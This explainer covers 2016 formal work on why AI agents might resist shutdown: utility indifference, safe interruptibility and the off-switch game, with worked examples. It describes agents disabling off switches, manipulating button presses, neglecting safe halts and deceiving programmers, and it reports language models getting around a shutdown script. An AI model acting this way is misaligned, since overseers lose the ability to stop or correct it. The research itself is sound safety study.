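# Utility indifference and uncertainty about objectives: two 2016 formal accounts of why an AI agent would accept being switched off

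## Why an agent with a goal may resist being switched off

An artificial agent that pursues a goal can have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it makes no further progress on the goal once it is off. In 2016 two groups of researchers published mathematical accounts of how to remove that reason. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, showed how a learning agent can go on learning its task as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *The Off-Switch Game*, described a robot that is unsure what its human wants. It treats a press of the switch as evidence that its plan was bad, so it benefits from leaving the switch working.

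### Terms and a small example

Both papers use a few terms from decision theory and reinforcement learning. A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes that better meet the agent's goal. Since the results of actions are rarely certain, the agent compares actions by *expected utility*, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical *reward* at each step and aims for the largest expected total, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *policy* specifies, for every situation, the action the agent takes or the probability of each action.

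The usual model of such an agent's world is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the rewards, and the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore how it reached that state. For an office robot, the states might include "in the corridor", "at the coffee machine" and "off". In the simplest models, the robot can't leave the off state, and it takes no more actions and collects no more reward there.

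Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to a robot, that being off is worth 0, and that someone will press the off switch with probability 0.4 before the robot is done. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If it first disables the switch, it finishes for certain and gets 10. Disabling the switch gains it 4, and a robot that maximises expected utility would accept any cost below 4 to do so. In general, write V for the value of finishing, S for the value of being off, p for the probability of a press and c for the cost of disabling the switch. The robot does better by disabling the switch whenever

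c < p(V − S).

This inequality has no term for survival. The robot has a stake in the switch only because V and S differ. That stake grows with p, so the robot that people are most likely to want to stop has the most to gain from preventing them. V is measured by the robot's own utility function, so the inequality stays the same even if the designers made a mistake and the task does harm.

A learning agent can come to resist being switched off without calculating that resistance serves its goal. Orseau and Armstrong describe an operator who occasionally presses a red button to stop a harmful sequence of actions. If the agent expected reward from that sequence, interruptions reduce its reward, and in the long run it may learn to avoid them, for example by disabling the button.

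### Self-preservation without an instinct

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known form. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including self-protection. These are tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a March 2008 talk on the paper (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*), he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so by its own standard any action that lets someone turn it off scores very low.

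Omohundro also argued that advanced systems would come to resemble expected-utility maximisers. An agent whose preferences do not fit this pattern can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws.

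An agent with a goal may resist being switched off because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), answering the common objection that machines will have no wish to survive unless somebody builds one in. He described a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. The robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, and that incentive would come from the errand alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, condensed the point to "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The AI researcher Yann LeCun's version of the objection was still circulating in 2019, when Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that death is not bad in itself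 for a machine but interferes with whatever objective it has.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called Omohundro's argument compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to give it a formal model. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questions the argument's step from one goal to all of an agent's goals. An agent may have several goals, he points out, and respect for human preferences could be among them. Staying on then helps with one goal and hurts another, and what the agent does depends on how it weighs them. In the example above, a robot that assigned a penalty of more than 4 to overriding its operators would leave the switch alone.

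In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued against simply adding that penalty. An agent that gains by deceiving its programmers but is penalized for "deception" has an incentive to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compared the plan to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Their objection is strong against a list of forbidden acts, but weaker against an agent that gives real weight to what people want, which is close to the agent that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later described.

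Experiments with language models provide some indirect evidence. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them, partway through, that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced that to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The experimenters had asked the models to finish the problems, so the result is consistent with the coffee robot example, but the models may instead have been confused about which instruction took priority. A follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team supports the second explanation, because resistance disappeared in the three models it tested once the prompt explained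 that they could comply by asking for the next problem as usual.

### Why a reward for shutting down does not settle the matter

The problem comes from the gap between V and S, so an obvious fix is to raise S, rewarding the agent for being off. This can stop the agent from resisting, but it can also give it a reason to bring about its own shutdown. If S is 15 in the example, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12, and disabling it is worth only 10, so the robot no longer resists. But getting someone to press the switch for certain is worth 15, which is more than leaving it alone.

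Soares and colleagues proved that an agent may try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, depending on the reward for shutting down. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. If the shutdown reward is below one threshold, the agent will give up some reward to make a press less likely; above another, it will give up some to make a press more likely. Suppose a robot gets 10 for finishing its task and has a 0.4 chance of being switched off. If disabling the switch reduces the task reward to 9, the robot disables it whenever the shutdown reward is below 7.5. If another action also reduces the task reward to 9 but raises the probability of a press to 0.9, the robot takes it whenever the shutdown reward is above 10.2. Between these figures it does neither, but the gap narrows as the actions reduce the task reward by less, and in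 the limit only a shutdown reward of exactly 10 is safe. That figure changes whenever the reward the agent expects from continuing changes. *Utility indifference* tries to keep the two incentives balanced as things change by adjusting the agent's reward so that it expects the same total whether or not it is shut down.

Soares and colleagues worried that an agent that seeks shutdown but cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose, if the reward were large enough, because people press the button when the agent misbehaves. Rewarding shutdown can also make an agent useless. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, set up a game in which an AI system has the right reward function with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.1, and added a large reward for shutting down to both. The system with the faulty function shuts down, as intended, but so does the system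 with the right one, so the humans get nothing from either.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) has since defended building such agents deliberately and argued that designers can overcome the manipulation problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law might govern AI agents, describes Vincent Conitzer's 2026 proposal for an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

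Soares and colleagues called an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist. They set at least four requirements:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
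4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The *shutdown problem* is narrower and concerns one crude form of correction, a button that stops the agent. Soares and colleagues studied it as a small formal model of the larger problem and did not expect to use the results in real machines. They wanted a utility function that would make the agent (1) shut down when someone presses the button, (2) have no incentive to prevent a press, (3) have no incentive to cause one, (4) build other agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands, and (5) otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. They knew of no function that met all five conditions.

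A shorter statement, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, requires an agent to shut down when told to, neither prevent nor cause the instruction, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The competence requirement matters as much as the others, since a machine that never does anything is easy to switch off. An agent could meet all these requirements and still fall short of corrigibility, for instance by not fixing a shutdown button that it had no part in breaking. Thorstad drops the ban on causing the instruction because he sees no reason to assume that an agent whose actions are about to lead to catastrophe should refrain from encouraging people to stop it.

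*Corrigibility* also raises an early doubt about the second of the 2016 answers. Soares and colleagues thought that an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and can learn more about it would still resist correction of any mistake in how its programmers had told it to learn. In their example, an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction would willingly find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them.

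### The papers in order

The first of the two lines of work began at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) proposed altering an agent's utility function so that the agent does not care how a chosen event turns out. *Corrigibility*, by Armstrong and Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, came out in October 2014, and MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2014). It was a paper for a workshop in Austin, Texas, on 25 and 26 January 2015. A second workshop paper that year, Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), adapted the 2010 idea to agents whose values change over time, so that they neither block nor encourage the change.

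*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, followed at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in June 2016. Orseau was at Google DeepMind in London, and Armstrong was still at FHI and was also a research associate at MIRI. They named the two 2015 papers as earlier attempts at the problem. When MIRI announced the paper on 1 June, it explained that utility indifference concerns programmers changing an agent's goals, while interruptibility concerns programmers intervening in its behaviour.

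The second line of work came from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Their paper *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), also from June 2016, described a game in which a human and a robot share one payoff, the human's, and only the human knows its details at the start. Later writers also call this an assistance game. *The Off-Switch Game*, which the same four released as a preprint in November 2016, applies that framework to a single decision about a switch. It appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2017. In September 2017, Ryan Carey published a reply, written with MIRI's support, in which he assessed the Berkeley approach against the 2015 requirements.

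## Utility indifference: compensating the agent for being shut down

Utility indifference replaces a fixed reward for shutting down with one based on the agent's expectations. When someone shuts the agent down, the reward raises or lowers its total utility to what it would have expected had it stayed on.

Armstrong began in 2010 with the example of a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. An AI that cares whether it is blown up must first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which might be only slightly harder for a very capable AI. An AI that values being blown up as much as succeeding would probably leave them alone, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail. Someone who knew how much the AI values a successful rebellion could give destruction the same value, but it would be simpler to set the value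 of rebellion to zero or lower. Armstrong wanted a method for people who can't read the AI's goals well enough to do that.

### How the compensation works

The method ties the compensation to a chance event. In Armstrong's 2015 description, a button sends a shutdown signal along a wire, where a random event lets the signal through or, very rarely, blocks it. The designers have to define only that event for the AI.

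Consider all the possible worlds that share one history up to the event. Write U₁ for the agent's expected utility if the signal gets through and U₀ for its expected utility if the event blocks the signal. Worlds with a blocked signal keep their ordinary utility u. In worlds where the signal gets through, the agent uses an adjusted utility:

v = u − U₁ + U₀.

Subtracting U₁ cancels the utility the agent expects from being shut down, and adding U₀ replaces it with the utility the agent would have expected if the signal had failed. This compensation is only a number that the agent uses to compare plans.

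For the robot that gets 10 for finishing its task and 0 for being off, U₁ is 0 and U₀ is 10. Being shut down now counts as 0 − 0 + 10 = 10. If the chance of shutdown is 0.4, the robot expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10, and if the chance is 0.9, it expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. In the general terms used earlier, with V for finishing, S for being off and p for the probability of shutdown, the expected total is

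p(S − S + V) + (1 − p)V = V,

and p has dropped out. Disabling the switch at a cost of 1 used to raise the robot's total from 6 to 9. Now it lowers the total from 10 to 9, and so does paying 1 to get someone to press the switch. If the robot finds a shortcut and expects 12 from its task, the credit rises to 12. After a setback that leaves it expecting 3, the credit falls to 3.

Armstrong proved that, in general, an agent with the adjusted utility makes the same decisions before the event whatever the event's probability. He recommended using something like a quantum measurement as the event, so that the agent could not change the probability or conclude that the signal was certain to get through. If it did conclude that, U₀ would be an average over impossible worlds and the formula would divide zero by zero.

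Indifference changes what the agent values and leaves its beliefs accurate. An apparently simpler way to get the same behaviour is to make the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button. Armstrong objected that "nobody will ever press the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and that planting a false belief in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable effects. *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an early post on indifference, adds that such a system might deduce that people had tampered with its beliefs and might change them back.

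The 2015 paper extended the method from shutdown to any change of goals. Suppose that an agent maximises u until a signal tells it to maximise v. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u),

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. Here E stands for an expected value, u→v for the signal getting through and u→u for the signal failing. Armstrong showed that, if utilities are bounded, the agent acts as a pure u-maximiser before the change and a pure v-maximiser after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. It does not plan around the change either. If it can raise u by 3 now or by 5 later, and the change is due in between, it waits for the 5. By the time it could collect, it no longer wants to.

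*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the advantages of these methods. Each requires only a fairly simple change to the agent's reward. Designers can make this change even when the reward is too complex for any human to understand, since it uses the agent's estimates of future reward and does not require knowing what earns that reward. The indifference should also persist in an agent far more capable than the people controlling it, because greater ability makes an agent better at getting what it values, and this agent does not value controlling the button.

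### Two utility functions and a correction term

Soares and colleagues built a variant of the method into their small model of shutdown, where the agent acts once before a possible press and once after. They started with two utility functions. U_N is the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to describe the agent's ordinary task, and U_S favours shutting down. The agent maximises U_N if nobody presses and U_S + f if somebody does. The correction term f depends on the agent's first action, a:

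f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The first part compensates the agent for the task utility it loses by being shut down, which removes its incentive to prevent a press of the shutdown button. The second part subtracts the utility the agent expects from the shutdown itself, which removes its incentive to cause a press.

After a press, f is a constant that the agent can no longer affect, so the agent maximizes U_S by shutting down. Before a press, the two branches have the same expected value, E[U_N | no press; a], and the agent chooses its first action to maximize that value. It will not give up any U_N to change the probability of a press. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery stays indifferent, because the bonus grows with its prospects. In a longer game, the designers would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

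An ordinary U_N-maximiser convinced that nobody would press the button would also calculate E[U_N | no press; a], so the two agents behave identically until the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues traced the failures of their construction to this equivalence.

### Neglecting the off switch

In one failure, an agent starting a construction project is about to write the software that will run all the heavy machinery. It can make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but Soares and colleagues proved that it will not write the software this way if doing so causes even the slightest loss or delay.

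Some invented figures show why. Suppose the agent gets a U_N of 10 if it writes the software without a safe halt, and 9.9 if it takes the time to add one. Suppose also that U_S is 0 for a safe stop and −1,000 if the machines run on after a press. Without the halt, f is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so a press leaves the agent with −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. With the halt, f is 9.9 − 0 = 9.9, so a press leaves it with 9.9. The agent skips the halt because f fully compensates it for the disaster.

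The same reasoning applies whenever the agent acquires hardware, rewrites its own code or builds another agent. Arbital's article on utility indifference, which credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, concludes that an AI able to modify itself would not keep its shutdown function. The article's moral is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

Armstrong accepted much of this. An indifferent AI has no reason to protect the button and may dismantle it for raw materials, so designers have to combine indifference with more active measures. The AI will also sacrifice anything it will value later for a little extra value now. Armstrong wrote that this is "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, though he allowed that the behaviour may be undesirable. In his view, indifference gives designers an AI with no motive to remove a key vulnerability.

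Armstrong also thought that a small tweak might solve the problem, and Soares and colleagues wrote that his version already avoids it. Their claim is hard to accept, because one of Armstrong's lemmas shows that an agent about to become a v-maximiser is indifferent between actions that affect only how much v it will achieve. Keeping the machines stoppable is such an action.

Soares and colleagues saw that two of their requirements conflict, because an agent can't both act exactly like a U_N-maximiser before the shutdown button is pressed and sacrifice U_N to stay easy to shut down. Designers can't tell it to put preserving the shutdown behaviour above everything else, because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Someone would have to decide how much weight to give the behaviour. U_S is also hard to write. An agent halfway through constructing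 a building might endanger people nearby if it dropped control of its machinery at once, but it might need hours or days if it had to dismantle its work first.

### Managing the news

The other failure gives the agent a reason to cause its shutdown button to be pressed. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, which has an expected value of 5, or build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button is left unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10. The correction term gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on how the coin lands.

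The toy version is harmless, but the same incentive could lead an agent to take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. If it could not reach the button, it might commit to doing damage after every disappointment so that people would press the button. And if it expected its programmers to shut it down when they heard what it regards as good news, it would have an incentive to change the programmers. Soares and colleagues compared this to the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 complaint that evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would indicate about the world, leads to an irrational policy of "managing the news".

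Another scheme described in the Arbital article has a similar flaw. It gives the two utility functions fixed weights, say 75% for the normal one and 25% for the shutdown one, regardless of how likely the button is to be pressed. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. It then behaves as if it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%.

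Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix this. The agent would ask what would have happened if the button had failed and everything else had stayed the same. It would then no longer treat the lack of a press as evidence of good luck. Armstrong's unreliable wire has this effect, as a discussion under the post *Double indifference is better indifference* showed. A critic imagined an AI that values paperclips, builds a helper and goes to sleep. The helper receives enough material for between 1 and 10 paperclips, with each number equally likely, and can press a button that changes the AI's goal to staples. If the helper never presses, the AI expects 5.5 paperclips. If the helper presses whenever it receives 5 or less, the average without a press is 8. If the AI is also credited with 8 after a press, it expects 8 overall from this trick.

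The post's author replied that the credit should be what the AI would have got if someone had pressed the button and the signal had then failed. The helper presses only after a poor delivery, so the credit is 3. The total is then ½ × 8 + ½ × 3 = 5.5, and the trick gains nothing. The critic accepted this answer. The same rule works for the coin. When the arm presses after tails, a failed signal would have left the agent with nothing, so the credit is 0 and building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

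The repaired agent still plans as though the signal will always fail. By the post's own admission, it would accept bets at any odds against its goal ever changing. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a post from May 2016, describes a more worrying consequence. An agent that plans for the rare case of a failed button also has to plan for how people would respond, and they might use bombs. Designers could tell people not to, but the post calls that solution brittle and unrealistic. It attributes the problem to the agent ignoring outcomes that make up most of the real probability.

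The compensation itself also has a weakness, because its size depends on the agent's own estimates. *Double Corrigibility*, another post from that month, points out that an agent expecting its goals to change has an incentive to alter how it makes estimates, because it gains by expecting a lot from its old goal and little from its new one. The incentive is limited, since the agent will later need the same estimates to make decisions. *Double indifference is better indifference* proposes a second layer of compensation to cancel this incentive, and shows that the original method is enough if each estimator is unbiased according to the current one.

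### Three uses of indifference

By 2017 the word "indifference" covered several methods, and Armstrong and O'Rourke separated them by aim. One aim, which they call *event-dependent rewards*, is to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate that event. Their example is a robot that works at the door of a concert and later at the bar. Half of the people arriving are old enough to drink, and judging by their looks is right two times in three. The robot can give someone a wristband, refuse one or check the person's ID. Each check lowers its reward by 1. Humans recheck a random 1% of attendees, correct any mistakes and deduct 1 from the robot's reward for each. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone who does not.

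Either reward alone produces sensible behaviour. With both, the robot gives everyone a wristband so it can sell more drinks. This earns it an average of 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *unriggable* if its probability, given any history so far, is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and *riggable* otherwise. Having a wristband is riggable, but being over 18 is not. One of their solutions replaces "this person has a wristband" in the reward with "this person would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". That depends only on the person's age, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands and serves the people it believes are old enough.

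This solution doesn't work if people want the actual event to control the agent, as with an off switch. For that case, Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on a rare event outside the agent's control, like the failure of Armstrong's wire. The robot's drink reward counts only for people whose ID a human has checked. The robot can't influence whose ID is checked and usually can't tell, so it has to treat everyone as though the check might have happened. It gives out wristbands honestly at the door, and at the bar it bases its decision on whether the customer is wearing one.

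*Effective disbelief* makes an agent act as if some event could never happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare two agents betting on a coin. One is certain that the coin will land tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds. The other has accurate beliefs, but its reward is fixed at a constant whenever the coin lands heads. It will also accept a bet that wins 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads, because the loss can't change its reward. They prove that the two kinds of agent always behave alike, provided the event is unriggable. A button press is riggable if the agent can build an arm to press the button, which is why the construction in Soares and colleagues' paper failed in its coin example.

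The remaining aim is *seamless transition*, in which an agent pursues one reward R up to a set time and another, R′, afterwards, without preparing for the change. Just after the change, it receives a one-off corrective reward:

C = (the best total it could still expect under R) − (the total it expects under R′).

This is Armstrong's 2015 compensation adapted to reinforcement learning. If the concert robot switches from its door reward to its bar reward between the two jobs, C cancels everything the robot stood to gain at the bar from extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging people by how old they look.

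Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledged that C is not stable, because an agent that deleted it would expect to lose nothing. They suggested subtracting slightly less than the full total under R′, which would give the agent a small reason to keep C and probably leave its behaviour unchanged. The correction must also use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong, or the agent will not calculate the two sides as equal.

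A commenter on the Arbital article thought the whole approach treated symptoms. In the commenter's view, the original hope was that corrigibility would follow from some kind of intellectual humility, which indifference does not provide. Armstrong and O'Rourke hoped that later research would move from indifference to agents that actively help people guide them towards better rewards. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, aimed more narrowly to add a safety layer that stops utility-maximising agents from resisting changes to their goals.

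Corrective rewards also apply when an agent's reward stays the same and only its behaviour changes, such as when an operator takes over a learning robot for a few steps. Orseau and Armstrong worked on that case in 2016.

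## Safe interruptibility: learning as if interruptions will not recur

Orseau and Armstrong used the example of a warehouse robot to show how human intervention can distort learning. The robot can sort boxes inside, for a reward of 0.6, or go out and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1 because that job matters more. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward for the trip. If a trip counts as one step, the average reward for going outside is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. A robot that learns from its rewards will end up staying inside, even though nobody changed the reward and the owners still want the boxes brought in.

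Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had already written a correct reward function. They asked how people could interrupt the agent during learning without biasing it towards behaviour that nobody wants. Armstrong's earlier compensatory rewards dealt with the bias from a single interruption, but the new method had to handle any number of them. The agent should keep learning its task and act as though each interruption were the last. This matters most when the interruptions really will end. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) give the example of a self-driving car that should not learn to rely on the supervisor who keeps it on the road during training, because the supervisor will not be there afterwards.

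### Interruptions as a forced policy

Orseau and Armstrong's main step was to treat an interruption as something that happens inside the agent, not in its environment. Operators temporarily replace the agent's behaviour without changing its observations, so it looks as if the agent has decided to do something else. The warehouse robot can still correctly learn that standing idle in the rain earns nothing, but it should not learn that going outside leads to standing idle.

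An *interruption scheme* consists of an initiation function I, a sequence of numbers θ and an interruption policy π_INT. The initiation function takes the agent's history h, meaning all its actions and observations so far, and returns a number from 0 to 1 for whether an interruption should begin. It might return 1 when the robot's sensors detect the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control. The interruption policy is the behaviour forced on the agent, such as stopping or stepping back from the edge. At step t, the number θ_t limits how likely the interruption is to take effect, so its actual probability is θ_t × I(h). If the agent's own policy is π, the interruptible version of that policy chooses action a with probability

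INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h).

Suppose an operator has pressed the button, so that I(h) = 1, and θ_t is 0.9. The agent then follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and carries on as before with probability 0.1. So θ_t is the probability that the agent obeys a press. It is part of the agent's design and doesn't describe how often people press. Orseau and Armstrong start it below 1 because an agent that people always stop in certain situations may never explore enough to learn its task. They also require it to approach 1 over time, so that the button eventually works almost always.

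### What the agent should learn

Such an agent might learn either of two policies. The *optimal policy*, π*, earns the most reward if nobody interrupts, which in the warehouse means carrying boxes. The *int-optimal policy* earns the most reward given that the interruptions continue, which means sorting boxes. An agent that simply maximised the reward it received would learn the int-optimal policy, but Orseau and Armstrong wanted it to learn the optimal one.

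Their definition of safe interruptibility lets the agent act with interruptions up to time t, which produces a history h_t, and then supposes that the interruptions stop. Write V*(h_t) for the total discounted reward the optimal policy would expect from that point on, and V_π(h_t) for what the agent's own policy π would expect. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θ_t rising to 1 for which

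V*(h_t) − V_π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞,

with probability 1. In words, interruptions may bias the agent for a while, but the bias has to fade until the agent behaves as well as if it had always known the best uninterrupted behaviour. This is the strong form. In the weak form, only the average of the gap over all steps so far has to shrink to zero, which leaves room for an agent that keeps exploring and so keeps having occasional bad spells. Both values start from the same history because, in a general environment, an agent can make mistakes that it can't undo. The comparison does not count those against it.

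The optimal policy meets this definition trivially, since the gap is always zero. Designers could therefore train an agent without any interruptions and add the button afterwards. The problem is harder when the agent has to keep learning while people interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong used a world with two states to prove that the int-optimal policy fails. The discount is 0.5, so each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. In state s₁, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and takes it to s₂. In s₂, action a also gives 1, but an interruption there forces the agent to take b, which gives 0.

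Without interruptions, always choosing a is best and is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the same policy is worth at most

1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) + 0.5 = 1.75,

where the last 0.5 generously assumes full reward from the third step on. Staying in s₁ and always choosing b is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The int-optimal agent therefore never enters s₂, which is the only place where anyone can interrupt it. If the interruptions stopped, it would still be getting 1.8 when it could have had 2. That gap of 0.2 never shrinks, so the policy fails even the weak form.

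By the same figures, a safely interruptible agent keeps going into s₂ and, for as long as people keep interrupting it, collects at most 1.75, less than the 1.8 it could have collected.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Each keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action there and continuing. When the agent takes a in s, receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards a new estimate:

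Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α × (new estimate).

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. The algorithms differ only in how they calculate the new estimate. The last row of the table is Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version of Sarsa.

| Algorithm | New estimate | Action used for the next state | Safely interruptible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | The action with the highest entry | Yes |
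| Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a_next) | The action the agent really takes next, forced or not | No |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | An action drawn from the agent's own policy | Yes |

Q-learning is an *off-policy* method that learns the value of the best behaviour, whatever the agent does. Sarsa is *on-policy*, so it learns the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, including the interruptions.

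In the two-state world, suppose the Q-learning and Sarsa tables are both already correct for a world without interruptions. Each state is then worth 2, so Q(s₂, a) is 2 and Q(s₂, b) is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent takes a in s₁, receives 1 and enters s₂, where an interruption forces it to take b. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in s₂, so its new estimate for a in s₁ is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as before. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action and gets 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If interruptions take effect on half the visits, Sarsa's estimates average 1.75. Its estimate for b in s₁ is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the Sarsa agent begins to favor b, which keeps it in s₁, where nobody can interrupt it.

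Q-learning does learn from the forced step. It updates the entry for b in s₂ with a reward of 0, which is the correct reward for that action. Interruptions change how often each entry is updated without changing the value it moves towards. If the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often, the table converges to the same values as it would without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong form, provided that the agent also explores less and less and, in the limit, picks the action with the highest entry. They proved that Sarsa fails even the weak form.

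Safe Sarsa changes one term in Sarsa's update. For the next state, it draws an action from the agent's own policy and uses that action's entry, whether or not the agent then takes that action. Interruptions therefore no longer affect this calculation, and Safe Sarsa also has the strong form of the property.

Armstrong and O'Rourke later worked out how these results relate to utility indifference by asking what corrective reward each algorithm needs after an interruption. For Q-learning the answer is zero. For Sarsa it is

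αγ [Q(s′, the agent's own action) − Q(s′, the forced action)].

In the example, this equals α × 0.5 × (2 − 1), which raises Sarsa's new estimate from 1.5 to 2.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post that Orseau and Armstrong cite, shows that deleting the data from interrupted runs can bias what an agent learns. In its example, an agent chooses between action a, which leads to a state worth 1/3 on average, and action b, which leads to one worth 1/2. After a, the agent sometimes ends up in a place where people always interrupt it. If the designers delete every run that reaches that place, only the good outcomes of a remain, and they are worth 2/3. The agent then prefers a, which also makes interruptions more likely. The bias persists even if people occasionally fail to interrupt the agent there.

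### Endless exploration and a button that sometimes fails

The proof for Q-learning needs the agent to keep exploring forever, and interruptions get in the way of that. Orseau and Armstrong considered agents that usually take the action with the highest entry but pick one at random with a small probability ε. They gave two schedules that leave enough exploration. In one, which depends on the number of times n that the agent has visited its current state,

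ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n,

where c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. The other depends only on the time t, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t.

The choice of schedule makes a large difference. With c′ = 1, an agent on the visit-count schedule obeys 90% of presses in a state after 100 visits to it and 99% after 10,000. On the time schedule, reaching 90% takes about 22,000 steps and reaching 99% takes more than 10⁴³. A smaller c′ makes the agent obedient sooner but leaves it less room to explore. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee. The schedules allow for the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt at every step, so an agent that people rarely interrupt could probably use a faster one. The button is still a poor emergency stop, because the agent sometimes ignores it by design.

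The Q-learning proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover irreversible damage or an off state that the agent can never leave. The guarantee is therefore better suited to a robot that people repeatedly move out of danger and restart than to a machine that someone wants to shut down permanently. It also holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent may stay biased.

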